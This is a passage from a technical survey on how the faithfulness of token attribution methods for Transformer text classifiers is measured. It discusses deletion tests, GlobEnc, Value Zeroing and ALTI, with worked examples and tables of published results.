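| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random numbers | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME did best on both faithfulness measures but agreed with people only slightly more than random scores did. Attention agreed with people most but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods. This is the gap between plausible and faithful explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg described. However, LIME may have an advantage on the faithfulness measures because it fits its scores to masked copies of the text.

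Sufficiency can be negative. LIME scored −0.079 on MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages, which means the classifier was on average more confident with the selected fragments than with the full text. DeYoung and colleagues proposed these measures but described how best to measure faithfulness as an open question.

### Keeping the top or masking the bottom

Some papers report sufficiency and others report AOPC for the least important tokens. If both tests hide tokens in the same way, keeping the top $k$ of $n$ tokens leaves the same text as masking the lowest $n-k$. In the example, keeping only "great" gives 0.90, as does masking "a", "film" and "truly".

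Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use this equivalence to define sufficiency as comprehensiveness with the ranking reversed. *Contribution Weights* (2026) also defines sufficiency as the change after masking the lowest-scored tokens. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, call masking the top tokens "disruption" and keeping only those tokens "recovery". They report the remaining probability instead of the drop, so low disruption and high recovery are good.

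The two papers average their scores over different steps. Edin and colleagues include every step, from one masked token to all of them. DeYoung and colleagues keep between 1% and 50% of the tokens, so their sufficiency score never includes a text with less than half its tokens masked. Averaging only over the steps that keep one or two words of "a truly great film" gives 0.04 for the first ranking and 0.235 for the second. This gap of 0.195 is twice the gap over all four steps. The average over all four steps also includes the step with everything masked, which is the same for any ranking and accounts for 0.115 of the first ranking's 0.135.

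### Accuracy under masking

A simpler alternative is to measure how often the model is still right after masking. Modarressi and colleagues average its accuracy over the masking levels. When they mask the highest-scored tokens first, a lower average indicates a better explanation. Atanasova and colleagues mask from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, and summarize the loss of performance as an area under a curve. They repeat this with random scores to check whether a method does better than chance.

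Accuracy is easy to understand, but it changes only when the predicted class changes. In the example, deleting two words lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.96 to 0.52, but the prediction is still "positive", so accuracy stays the same. Accuracy also depends on the correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep out of faithfulness tests.

Probability-based tests can also use true labels. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) measures the drop in probability for the true class, while DeYoung and colleagues measure it for the predicted class. The two classes differ whenever the model is wrong. If the attributions explain the model's wrong answer, a drop in the probability of the right answer is weak evidence of their faithfulness.

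### Training a new model on the selected tokens

A third kind of score comes from a system built to give faithful explanations rather than to test them. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) trained one model on full texts and used its attention weights or gradients to score the input tokens. They then kept the highest-scored 10% to 30% of each text, either as separate words or as one continuous passage, and trained a second classifier on these extracts alone. The extract is a faithful explanation of the second classifier's answer in the sense that the classifier saw nothing else.

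The table gives the second classifier's F1 score when the extracts consist of separate words.

| Task and share of text kept | Full text | Chosen by gradients | Chosen by attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of single sentences, 20% | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Topics of news articles, 20% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Findings of medical trials, 10% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, 30% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
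| Questions about a passage, 20% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Modarressi and colleagues turned this procedure into a faithfulness test. They train a new BERT model on the top 20% of tokens for single-sentence tasks and the top 40% for two-sentence tasks, and treat its performance as a measure of sufficiency. The advantage is that the new model is trained on fragments, so they are not outside its training distribution.

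However, the test measures whether the selected words are informative for a new model, which is not quite the same as whether the original model used them. Jain and colleagues say that their scoring method need not be faithful to the original model. The new model could learn to use words that the original ignored. In principle, the selected words could even act as a code for the label. If an attribution method selected commas in negative reviews and full stops in positive ones, the new model could classify the reviews perfectly from the punctuation alone.

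Judging by the results for attention, the two kinds of test may well favour different methods. In the table, attention clearly beats gradients on three tasks, but in ERASER, gradients had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets. The two papers used different models and took attention from different places, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

The test is also easy to pass on long, repetitive texts. Jain and colleagues asked people to classify film reviews from extracts, and people reached 84% accuracy even when the extracts were random continuous passages. A score of 0.94 on these reviews is therefore weaker evidence about the ranking than a similar score on single sentences would be.

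### Choices that change the results

Papers that report "AOPC" or "comprehensiveness" often hide tokens in different ways. Ferrando and colleagues delete them, which shifts every later word to a new position. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids this by leaving the text intact and preventing all positions from attending to the chosen tokens. Modarressi and colleagues replace tokens with BERT's mask token, which appeared constantly in BERT's training because the model was trained to fill in hidden words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also uses mask tokens, for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

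Many models that generate text have no such token. Edin and colleagues use the end-of-sequence token for GPT-2, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read images and text, replaces words in the question with a padding token. Jantsch and colleagues set the embeddings to zero. *Contribution Weights* instead sets the token's value vectors to zero in every layer. All of these can give the model inputs unlike anything in its training data, and no choice is obviously neutral. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing methods only under identical replacements.

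Hiding a token normally changes the attention weights among the remaining tokens. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, also propose a version of their test that freezes these weights at their original values. Vector-based methods treat the attention weights as fixed too, so the frozen version probably favors them in a comparison with gradient-based methods.

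The masking levels also differ. *Tracing the Evidence* divides the tokens into at most 20 equal groups, because a separate run for every token would be too slow. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* lets the number of masked tokens vary from text to text. Fixed percentages are a problem for short texts. Texts in e-SNLI, one of ERASER's datasets, average 16 tokens, so the 1% and 5% levels are both less than one token, and the result depends on how the program rounds.

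Researchers must also decide what counts as a token. BERT splits some words into pieces, and masking one piece of a long word may leave enough for the model to predict the rest. Jain and colleagues add up the attention scores of a word's pieces and select whole words, which favors words with many pieces. Most papers never mask special tokens such as CLS and SEP. Modarressi and colleagues note that the scores of these tokens then don't affect the result, so a method can give SEP an absurdly high score without penalty. *Tracing the Evidence* also excludes the markers that structure a chat. On two of their three datasets, Jantsch and colleagues mask only the supporting paragraph or the review and keep the rest of the prompt.

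Some rankings also ignore signs. *Tracing the Evidence*, for example, orders tokens by the absolute size of their scores.

Finally, measuring the drop in probability can rank deletions differently from measuring the drop in logits. With two classes, the difference between their logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the example, masking "film" first lowers the positive probability by only 0.02, from 0.96 to 0.94, while masking "truly" after "great" lowers it by 0.08, from 0.60 to 0.52. But the logit difference drops by 0.43 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. Probabilities near 1 change little even when the evidence behind them changes a good deal. Studies of text generation use other measures, including the probability of the correct next token (Jantsch and colleagues) and the change in perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text (*Contribution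 Weights*).

These differences affect published scores. For BERT on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, Ferrando and colleagues report a comprehensiveness of 0.223 for integrated gradients and 0.317 for their own method, ALTI. Modarressi and colleagues report AOPC values of 0.340 and 0.416 for the same two methods. Part of the gap between the papers may come from the formula printed by Ferrando and colleagues. It has five levels, one of which is 0%, but divides by six, so even a probability that fell from 1 to 0 at the first deletion would score only 0.67. ALTI scores higher than integrated gradients in both papers, but the numbers should not be compared across them. The best achievable AOPC also depends on the model, so methods should be compared only on the same model.

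### Rankings and the size of scores

A good result on a deletion test shows that the ranking finds tokens whose masking changes the output. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) suggests calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking", a more accurate name than "faithfulness".

A deletion test depends only on how the scores rank the words, so it does not show that the size of each score is right. Suppose one method gives "great", "truly", "film" and "a" the scores 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. The first heat map attributes the prediction almost entirely to "great", and the second spreads it nearly evenly. Both have the same ranking, so both get an AOPC of 0.43. The test therefore does not support reading the scores in a heat map as shares of responsibility.

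"Soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency try to take the sizes of the scores into account. They require scores between 0 and 1, which they treat as probabilities. For sufficiency, a token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding with probability 0.8 and otherwise gets a vector of zeros. For comprehensiveness, the same token keeps its embedding with probability 0.2. Both tests then measure how much the model's predictions have shifted.

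Huang and Chan found that a method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text in this sufficiency test, so it can look better without explaining the model any better. Scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 keep an average of 1.6 words out of four, while their square roots rank the words in the same order but keep an average of 2.4. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same average share of words. With that correction, they found no dominant method on soft sufficiency in experiments with Llama and Mistral models.

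The correction makes the comparison fairer but removes some of the information about size that the soft tests were meant to use. After the correction, the four scores above become identical to their square roots, so the test cannot show whether "great" should score twice as high as "truly" or only 1.4 times as high.

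## GlobEnc and Value Zeroing: scoring a method by its agreement with another

Researchers can test a new method by comparing its scores with scores they already trust, instead of deleting tokens in order of their scores. GlobEnc (2022) compared its whole-model scores with gradient×input, and Value Zeroing (2023) compared its whole-model scores with the effect of blanking out one word at a time.

### How GlobEnc works

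GlobEnc extends Kobayashi and colleagues' split of the attention block to the end of the layer. It adds the second residual connection and the second layer normalization but leaves out the feed-forward network, which cannot be split exactly.

Let $z_{i \leftarrow j}$ be the part of the attention block's output at position $i$ that comes from position $j$. Modarressi and colleagues kept only what the residual connection carries and applied the second layer normalization to each part:

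$$x'_{i \leftarrow j} \approx \frac{z_{i \leftarrow j} - m(z_{i \leftarrow j})}{s_i} \odot \gamma.$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the part's components, $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the complete vector at position $i$, and $\gamma$ is the learned scale. The feed-forward network still affects $s_i$, because the complete vector includes its output. But dividing all the parts at a position by the same $s_i$ can't change their relative sizes.

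The L2 norm of each part gives a matrix of token-to-token scores for the layer, and rollout multiplies the matrices of all the layers. GlobEnc doesn't need rollout's fixed half share for the residual connection, because its matrices already include the connection's actual contribution. The row for CLS in the final product gives one score per input token. These scores are unsigned, and they are the same for every class because GlobEnc stops before the classification head.

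### The correlation with gradient×input

Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2 (sentiment), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) and HateXplain (hate speech). For every validation text, they computed the Spearman rank correlation between each method's scores and gradient×input, which they reduced to one number per token with the L2 norm. The table gives the average correlations, all with rollout.

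| Scores for each layer | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, with a measured share for the residual connection | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths and residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus the first layer normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc (both layer normalizations) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

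Most of the improvement comes from vector lengths and the residual connection. The two layer normalizations together add only 0.03 to 0.06. Rollout matters too. Without it, GlobEnc's scores for the last layer alone had a correlation of 0.41 on SST-2. The full method also had higher correlations than the simpler ones on BERT-large (0.83 on SST-2) and on ELECTRA, a related model (0.64).

Oddly, the results collapse when the analysis includes only the first layer normalization. Modarressi and colleagues found that a few components of the learned scales have extreme values. Where the first normalization has an unusually large scale, the second tends to have an unusually small one, and vice versa. They suspect that the two partly cancel out. For example, suppose two parts are (1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5), with lengths of 1.00 and 0.54. If the first normalization multiplies the second component by 10,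 the lengths become 1.41 and 5.00, and the smaller part now looks far more important. If the second normalization multiplies the same component by 0.1, the original order returns. An analysis that stops between the two normalizations would be exact for that point in the network but still give misleading scores.

They also checked single layers on 256 examples from SST-2, again comparing the scores with gradients. Here they took the derivative of each vector leaving a layer with respect to each vector entering it, and multiplied it by the entering vector. The scores with only the first layer normalization again agreed much less with the gradients than GlobEnc's did. Computing the gradient maps took about 2 hours, while all the other analyses took 5 seconds. This is an advantage for token-to-token maps of every layer, but not for ordinary input scores, since gradient×input needs only one backward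 pass per text.

### What agreement with gradients can show

This design can't show that a vector-based method is more faithful than gradient×input, because gradient×input gets a perfect score by definition and any disagreement with it counts as an error by the vector-based method.

Suppose a model processing "a truly great film" relies most on "great", then "truly", "film" and "a", but gradient×input ranks them "great", "film", "truly", "a". A method that makes the same mistake has a correlation of 1 with gradient×input, while a method that gives the correct order has a correlation of 0.8. So a method with a correlation of 0.77 could be worse than gradient×input, about as good, or better.

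The result also depends on the version of gradient×input. Here both gradient×input and GlobEnc use unsigned L2 norms, and GlobEnc would probably have agreed less with a signed sum. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Value Zeroing, objects to scoring a method by its agreement with a gradient-based one, because gradient methods often disagree with one another.

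The correlations are still some evidence of faithfulness. Attention weights produce rankings almost unrelated to the gradient's, which counts against them because gradient methods had done well in earlier deletion tests. The correlations also suggest that GlobEnc should perform about as well as gradient×input in other tests. In a later deletion test on SST-2, Modarressi and colleagues measured an AOPC of 0.307 for GlobEnc and 0.310 for gradient×input.

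### How Value Zeroing works

Value Zeroing avoids the problem of splitting the feed-forward network by running it. To find out how much position $j$ contributes to position $i$ in a layer, Mohebbi and colleagues set the value vector of token $j$ to zero and recompute the layer's output. They leave the attention weights and the residual connection alone, so the only thing missing is the content that other positions would have collected from $j$. The score is the cosine distance between the original output $x'_i$ and the new one:

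$$\text{score}_{i \leftarrow j} = 1 - \cos\big(x'_i,\; x'^{\,\neg j}_i\big).$$

If the output changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0), the cosine is 0.71 and the score is 0.29. If it changes to (0.5, 0.5), the score is zero, because cosine distance measures only changes in direction. The scores are unsigned, like GlobEnc's. The method is also slower than a split, since each layer must run again for every token.

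Value Zeroing is strictly a perturbation method, since it changes values inside the model and does not decompose vectors into sums of parts. I group it with the vector-based methods because it also produces a token-to-token matrix for each layer and combines the layers with rollout.

### The tests of Value Zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues tested BERT on sentences in which a cue word, such as the subject, determines whether another word should be singular or plural. They masked that other word and measured how much each method attributed the masked word's vector to the cue. Across the layers, Value Zeroing gave the cue more weight than the other vector-based methods did, while attention weights gave it less than random scores did.

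A cue's high score is correct only if the model uses the cue, so they also trained a simple classifier, or probe, to recover "singular" or "plural" from the masked word's vector at each layer. They expected the probe to do better at layers where a method reported more reliance on the cue. In the fine-tuned model, the probe's performance jumped at layers 4 and 9, where Value Zeroing also showed a strong contribution from the cue. The table gives the rank correlation across layers between the probe's performance and the cue's score.

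| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Vector lengths | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc without rollout | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.86 | −0.77 |
| Gradient×input | −0.96 | −0.99 |

The comparison is unfair to the gradient methods. The probe improves steadily through the network because information about number accumulates in the masked word's vector. The gradient's score for the cue falls steadily over the same layers, so the correlation between the two is close to −1. By the later layers, the masked word's vector may already hold the information. The model would then no longer need the cue's own position, and a low gradient score for the cue could be correct.

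Only the third test concerns faithfulness over the whole model. Mohebbi and colleagues replaced one token at a time with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct word dropped, considering only that word and its wrong-number alternative. The next table gives the rank correlation between these drops, called leave-one-out scores, and each method's scores for the input tokens.

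| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| DeepLift | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Gradient×input | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Vector lengths | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Vector lengths and residual connection | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |

Unlike GlobEnc's test, this one could show a method outperforming gradient-based ones, and Value Zeroing came first. But all the correlations were low, and after fine-tuning Value Zeroing's was only 0.02 higher than that of DeepLift, a gradient-based method that compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input.

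The two papers also differ on the residual connection. Including it when measuring vector lengths raised the correlation with gradient×input from 0.44 to 0.73 on SST-2, but lowered the correlation with leave-one-out scores from 0.19 to 0.03 in the model before fine-tuning. The tasks differ too, so the choice of standard may not fully explain the opposite results. Mohebbi and colleagues think that measuring vector lengths lets the residual connection dominate. They point out that the vector it carries already contains context mixed in by earlier layers. This is a fair objection to treating the small context shares reported by Kobayashi and colleagues as evidence that BERT hardly mixes words.

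### The dispute over leave-one-out scores

Leave-one-out scores come from the model's actual behaviour, which makes them a more direct standard than gradients. But occlusion produces the same scores, so comparing a method with them still tests its agreement with another attribution method. Value Zeroing also removes one token at a time, which may give it an advantage.

In the DecompX paper, Modarressi and colleagues called the test oversimplified because it misses interactions between words, as in their example "The movie was great and amusing". Suppose the positive probability is 0.98 for the full sentence, 0.96 without "great", 0.95 without "amusing" and 0.50 without both. The leave-one-out scores are 0.02 and 0.03, but removing both words lowers the probability by 0.48. If removing "movie" lowered the probability by 0.04, methods that rank "movie" above both adjectives would do better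 on the test.

This objection is weaker for the sentences Mohebbi and colleagues used, because they contain no second cue. In one example, blanking out the subject "pictures" lowered the probability of the correct verb by 0.99. The gradient methods tended to highlight "hat", a noun that doesn't match the verb in number, while Value Zeroing highlighted "pictures".

I think the rank correlation is a bigger problem in such sentences, because it gives equal weight to every place in the ranking even though most of the words hardly matter. In a six-word example, the cue might have a leave-one-out score of 0.99 and the other words scores between 0.001 and 0.005. A method that ranks the cue first but reverses the other five would have a correlation of −0.14, while one that ranks the cue last but orders the other five correctly would have a correlation of 0.14. The method that missed the only important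 word would therefore score higher. This might also help explain why every method in the table scored so poorly.

Modarressi and colleagues also used deletion tests to evaluate Value Zeroing on RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned for SST-2 and MNLI, and found that it performed poorly. They acknowledged that they had used classifiers, whereas Mohebbi and colleagues had used a model that filled in a masked word, but they attributed the conflicting results mainly to the leave-one-out test. A weak leave-one-out test could explain why Value Zeroing did well in the earlier paper, but not why it did badly in the deletion tests. Modarressi and colleagues' other criticism, that Value Zeroing depends on rollout, is a more likely explanation for the poor results. Its scores also don't take the classification head into account.

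### Later work with Value Zeroing

Two of the Value Zeroing group's later papers provide evidence relevant to this criticism, though none answers it directly. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) studied speech recognition on 1,000 recordings in French, where "livre" and "livres" sound the same and a word such as "le" or "les" determines the spelling. One of the models was Whisper, which has an encoder for audio and a decoder that writes the text. Value Zeroing indicated that the cue affected Whisper mainly through the text already written, and removing the cue confirmed this. Silencing it in the audio hardly changed the model's confidence in the right spelling, while blanking it out in the written text reduced confidence substantially. However, each target had only one cue, and the paper leaves cases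 with several cues for future work.

Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, studied such cases using Wikipedia biographies with two to six words that indicate a person's gender. They had BERT and GPT-2 predict the last pronoun. According to Value Zeroing, BERT drew mostly on the first cue and GPT-2 on the later ones. They noted that such scores show what information reaches the pronoun's vector, but not whether the model uses it for the prediction. They therefore replaced each cue's value vector with one from a copy of the text with all the genders reversed, and measured the drop in the probability of the correct pronoun.

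The results largely matched, except in GPT-2 when the only two cues were a first and last name, where replacing the first name had the larger effect. This agreement supports Value Zeroing's layer-by-layer scores, which don't involve rollout. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the check also changes one token at a time and could miss the joint effect of several cues. Both methods also change value vectors, so they are not fully independent.

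Researchers still use the method. *Listening or Reading?* (2025) applies it to speech translation to find out whether a model relies on the audio or on its own transcript, and describes the method as more reliable than attention weights.

The most recent comparison tests whether attributions help another model. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) fed attribution maps from large translation models into the attention mechanism of a smaller student model. They tested translation from German, French and Arabic into English. Attention weights, Value Zeroing and a gradient method applied to a layer's activations improved the student's translations most. Integrated gradients, gradient×input, DeepLift and two other gradient methods gave smaller and less consistent improvements.

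The top group therefore includes a gradient method as well as Value Zeroing, so the result doesn't favour either family as a whole. It also doesn't directly measure faithfulness. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps using the target translation, so a map can help the student by revealing information about it. They also found that the student gained most from maps that another Transformer could easily learn to reproduce, and attention maps were the easiest. That probably gives an advantage to any method whose output resembles attention, whether or not that output reflects what the original model relied on.

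## ALTI: the first reported win over gradient methods

GlobEnc's evaluation could only show how closely the method resembled gradient×input. Ferrando and colleagues instead compared their vector-based method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), with gradient-based methods in deletion tests, and reported that ALTI was more faithful. Modarressi and colleagues later cited this result when they described vector-based methods as the more promising family.

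ALTI uses Kobayashi and colleagues' exact split of the attention block's output into one part per position. It leaves out everything after the attention block, including the second layer normalization that GlobEnc covers. Like GlobEnc, it turns each part into a single number and combines the layers with rollout. The main difference from GlobEnc is how it computes that number.

### Why lengths can mislead

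GlobEnc scores each token's contribution to an output vector by its L2 norm, which ignores direction. Suppose the output is (2, 1), the sum of (3, 1) from one token and (−1, 0) from another. Their norms are about 3.16 and 1, so the tokens get shares of about 0.76 and 0.24. The second contribution points away from the output, but its token gets a positive share, as if it supported the output.

A Transformer's full vectors tend to point in similar directions, but Ferrando and colleagues found that this is less true of the parts. This makes the parts' lengths unreliable, since length would be a good enough measure only if all the parts pointed in much the same direction.

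A few components with extreme values cause another problem. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five components account for most of the variation in similarity between a model's vectors, even though they do not drive the model's behaviour. The L2 norm squares every component, so it exaggerates the large ones. For example, a vector with one component of 20 and zeros elsewhere has an L2 norm of 20, twice that of a vector with 100 components of 1 and zeros elsewhere. The L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values, is 20 for the first vector and 100 for the second.

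Extreme components also occur in newer models. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found them in the last layer of many language models, where they help to predict frequent words. Reducing their weight is therefore not always an improvement.

### The contribution formula

ALTI scores a part by how close it comes to the whole output. Let $z_i$ be the attention block's output at position $i$, and $z_{i \leftarrow j}$ the part that comes from position $j$. The L1 distance between them is

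$$d_{i \leftarrow j} = \lVert z_i - z_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert_1,$$

and the contribution of position $j$ is

$$c_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \lVert z_i \rVert_1 - d_{i \leftarrow j}\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \lVert z_i \rVert_1 - d_{i \leftarrow k}\big)}.$$

The term $\lVert z_i \rVert_1$ is the L1 distance from the output to the zero vector. A part therefore gets a positive score only if it is closer to the output than the zero vector is. In the example, $\lVert z_i \rVert_1$ is 3.

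| Part | Share by L2 norm | L1 distance from the output | 3 minus the distance | ALTI score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 1) | 0.76 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.24 | 4 | −1, raised to 0 | 0 |

ALTI gives the opposing token a score of zero instead of a negative score. A token with no influence would also score zero, but without the opposing token the output would have been (3, 1).

The formula can also penalize a part for being too large. If (2, 1) were the sum of (4, 2) and (−2, −1), the first part would point in the same direction as the sum but lie at a distance of 3 from it, so its score would be zero. The second part would also score zero, so the shares would be undefined. This is probably rare in real texts, where the vector at a position is usually the sum of many smaller parts.

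Rollout then multiplies the layers' contribution matrices, $C = C^{(L)} \cdots C^{(2)}\, C^{(1)}$, and the CLS row of the product gives the score of each input token. A token that scores zero in one layer can still have a nonzero final score. Suppose the scores of 1 and 0 above come from the second layer of a two-layer model, and in the first layer token 1 contributed 0.7 to position 1 and token 2 contributed 0.3. Token 2's final score is then 0.3, because some of its content had already reached position 1.

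### The deletion results

Ferrando and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency on three review datasets (SST-2, IMDB and Yelp) and one dataset that tests subject-verb agreement. For integrated gradients, they used 100 steps and the mask token as the baseline. The table gives BERT's comprehensiveness scores on two of the datasets.

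| Method | SST-2 | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 |

ALTI beat integrated gradients by 0.094 on both datasets. The unusual divisor in the paper's comprehensiveness formula can't explain the gap, because it shrinks every method's score by the same factor.

Ferrando and colleagues report average gains over integrated gradients of 58% in comprehensiveness and 38% in sufficiency. The gains in the table are 42% and 44%, so larger gains elsewhere must have raised the comprehensiveness average. A low baseline can make a relative gain large. An increase from 0.05 to 0.10 would count as a 100% gain, although it is only about half the absolute gain on SST-2.

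GlobEnc did worse than integrated gradients on both datasets, so ALTI's win does not extend to vector-based methods in general. On SST-2, ALTI and GlobEnc differed by 0.143, more than ALTI and integrated gradients did. Modarressi and colleagues later ranked the three methods in the same order on SST-2, but found that ALTI did worse than the gradient methods on two sentence-pair tasks.

The paper also gives two different scores for ALTI with BERT on Yelp, 0.255 in one table and 0.221 in another. This difference of 0.034 is more than a third of ALTI's lead over integrated gradients on SST-2, so small gaps between methods in these tables deserve little weight.

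ALTI's treatment of opposing tokens may have helped it. Ferrando and colleagues reduced the gradient vectors to unsigned scores, which are at a disadvantage in deletion tests because they can give high ranks to words that count against the predicted class. ALTI gives a score of zero to any part that opposes the layer's output, which may push some of these words down the ranking. Opposing the output corresponds only roughly to opposing the predicted class, because a part can oppose the output vector without opposing the class.

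Signed gradient scores might not have closed the gap. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of reducing gradient vectors to single scores by measuring how many top-ranked tokens they had to replace before the prediction changed. In most cases, the L2 norm did much better than a reduction based on multiplying the gradient by the input.

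### What the distance measure contributes

ALTI and GlobEnc cover different parts of the layer, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of ALTI's new measure. A leave-one-out test in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* provides a closer comparison, because it includes a method that takes the L2 norms of the same attention-block parts that ALTI uses and, like ALTI, combines the layers with rollout. The table gives the rank correlations between each method's scores and the effect of blanking out single words in BERT.

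| Measure applied to the attention-block parts | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 norm | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| ALTI's L1 distance | 0.17 | 0.19 |

This supports Ferrando and colleagues' choice, and it comes from a group with a rival method. But ALTI did not clearly outperform gradient methods on the test, and its correlations are still low.

The distance measure did not help for single layers. In the probing test by Mohebbi and colleagues, ALTI without rollout had correlations of −0.01 before fine-tuning and −0.12 after, while L2 norms of the same parts reached 0.12 and 0.17. They concluded that ALTI depends on rollout and scores individual layers poorly.

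ALTI also measures contributions between the two layer normalizations, where Modarressi and colleagues had found that a few enlarged components made L2 norms misleading. In the earlier example, the first normalization turned the parts (1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5) into (1, 1) and (0.2, 5). L2 norms then give the second part a share of 0.78, and ALTI gives it 0.72, so ALTI reduces the distortion but still ranks the parts in the wrong order. ALTI should help more with a real vector of hundreds of components, where a single extreme value makes up less of the L1 total.

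### Ten models with different seeds

Ferrando and colleagues also tested stability by comparing explanations of the same texts across 10 BERT models that differed only in the random seed used in training. They found that ALTI's explanations varied less from model to model than those of the gradient methods, and described this as greater robustness.

The test follows Zafar and colleagues, who reasoned that models making the same predictions should have the same explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, different explanations for two such models count against a method, but matching explanations are much weaker evidence for it, because a proof would have to cover every model that makes the same predictions.

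The assumption itself is doubtful for BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples, between 83.6% and 84.8%. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on a test of whether they could tell that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The copies had evidently learned different rules, perhaps because some relied more on word order than others. A faithful method might have to explain them differently, even on sentences where they all give the same answer. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) likewise warns that different attributions for separately trained models may reflect real differences in the models' behaviour.

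A method can also be stable because it ignores the model. If it always gave the first word the highest score, its explanations would be identical for all 10 models. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that simply minimizing an explanation's sensitivity leads, in the extreme, to a constant, trivial explanation.

Less extreme versions of this occur in practice. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn and no position should have mattered more than another. They pooled the top-ranked tokens from 10 BERT models with different seeds and measured how unevenly these were spread over the 20 positions, from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. Plain gradients scored between 0.39 and 0.53 on the three datasets, and integrated gradients between 0.11 and 0.23. A preference for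 certain positions that remains after pooling 10 models would make explanations look stable without reflecting the input. Kamp and colleagues did not test any vector-based methods, so whether ALTI has similar biases remains an open question.

A stability test therefore needs a second comparison, with a model whose explanations ought to be different. Zafar and colleagues first compared two trained models that had started with different random classification heads. For the second comparison, they paired a trained model with a copy that had the same Transformer layers but a new, untrained head. For each pair, they took the top 25% of tokens from each model's ranking and divided the number of tokens that appeared in both sets by the number that appeared in at least one. The table gives the average overlap for four datasets and four kinds of model.

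| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and copy with an untrained head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradients | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Plain gradients look more stable than integrated gradients in the first column, but the second column shows that this stability depends little on what the head has learned. Only SHAP gives clearly different explanations when the head is untrained.

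Ferrando and colleagues did not run the second comparison, but ALTI's result follows from its formula. ALTI does not use the classification head, so replacing the head would leave every score unchanged, for an overlap of 100%. The test with 10 seeds is also uneven, because gradients pass through the head. Differences between the heads therefore affect gradient-based scores directly, but can affect ALTI's only through each head's effect on the other layers during training.

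### One map for every class

Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI ignores the classification head and so can't give class-specific explanations. Its scores measure how much each token contributed to the final CLS vector. Swapping the head's outputs for "positive" and "negative" would therefore flip every prediction without changing any ALTI map.

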